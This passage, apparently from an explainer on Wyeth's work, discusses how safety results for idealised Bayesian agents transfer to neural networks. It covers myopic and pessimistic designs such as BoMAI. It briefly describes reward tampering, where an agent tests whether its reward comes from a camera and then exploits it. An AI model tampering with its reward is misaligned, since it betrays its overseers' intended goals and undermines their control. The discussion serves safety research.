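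A predictor with no goals can have the problems in the second row. How serious they are depends on how much probability it gives to unusual hypotheses, which may be where a network's bias differs most from the universal prior. Reward tampering belongs in both rows, because the agent must consider the hypothesis that the reward comes from the camera and must also value the reward enough to test that hypothesis.

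The results in the third row, which include most of the safety guarantees, are the hardest to transfer because they require correct weights even for hypotheses that ordinary data can't tell apart. The proof that an agent grows more confident after surviving danger assumes exact Bayesian reasoning, but a similar bias arises under much weaker assumptions. For example, if developers train a network only on the logs of machines that survived the riverbank, the network will underestimate the danger whatever learning method they use.

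Wyeth hopes engineers can still approximate some of the safer designs. They could make a system myopic, as BoMAI is, by training it only on short-term feedback. They could make it pessimistic by having it detect unfamiliar situations, perhaps by combining several expert models, and act cautiously in them. The proofs wouldn't cover such a system. A detector that missed one unfamiliar situation in a million would have an excellent average score, but a mistake in that one situation could be disastrous.
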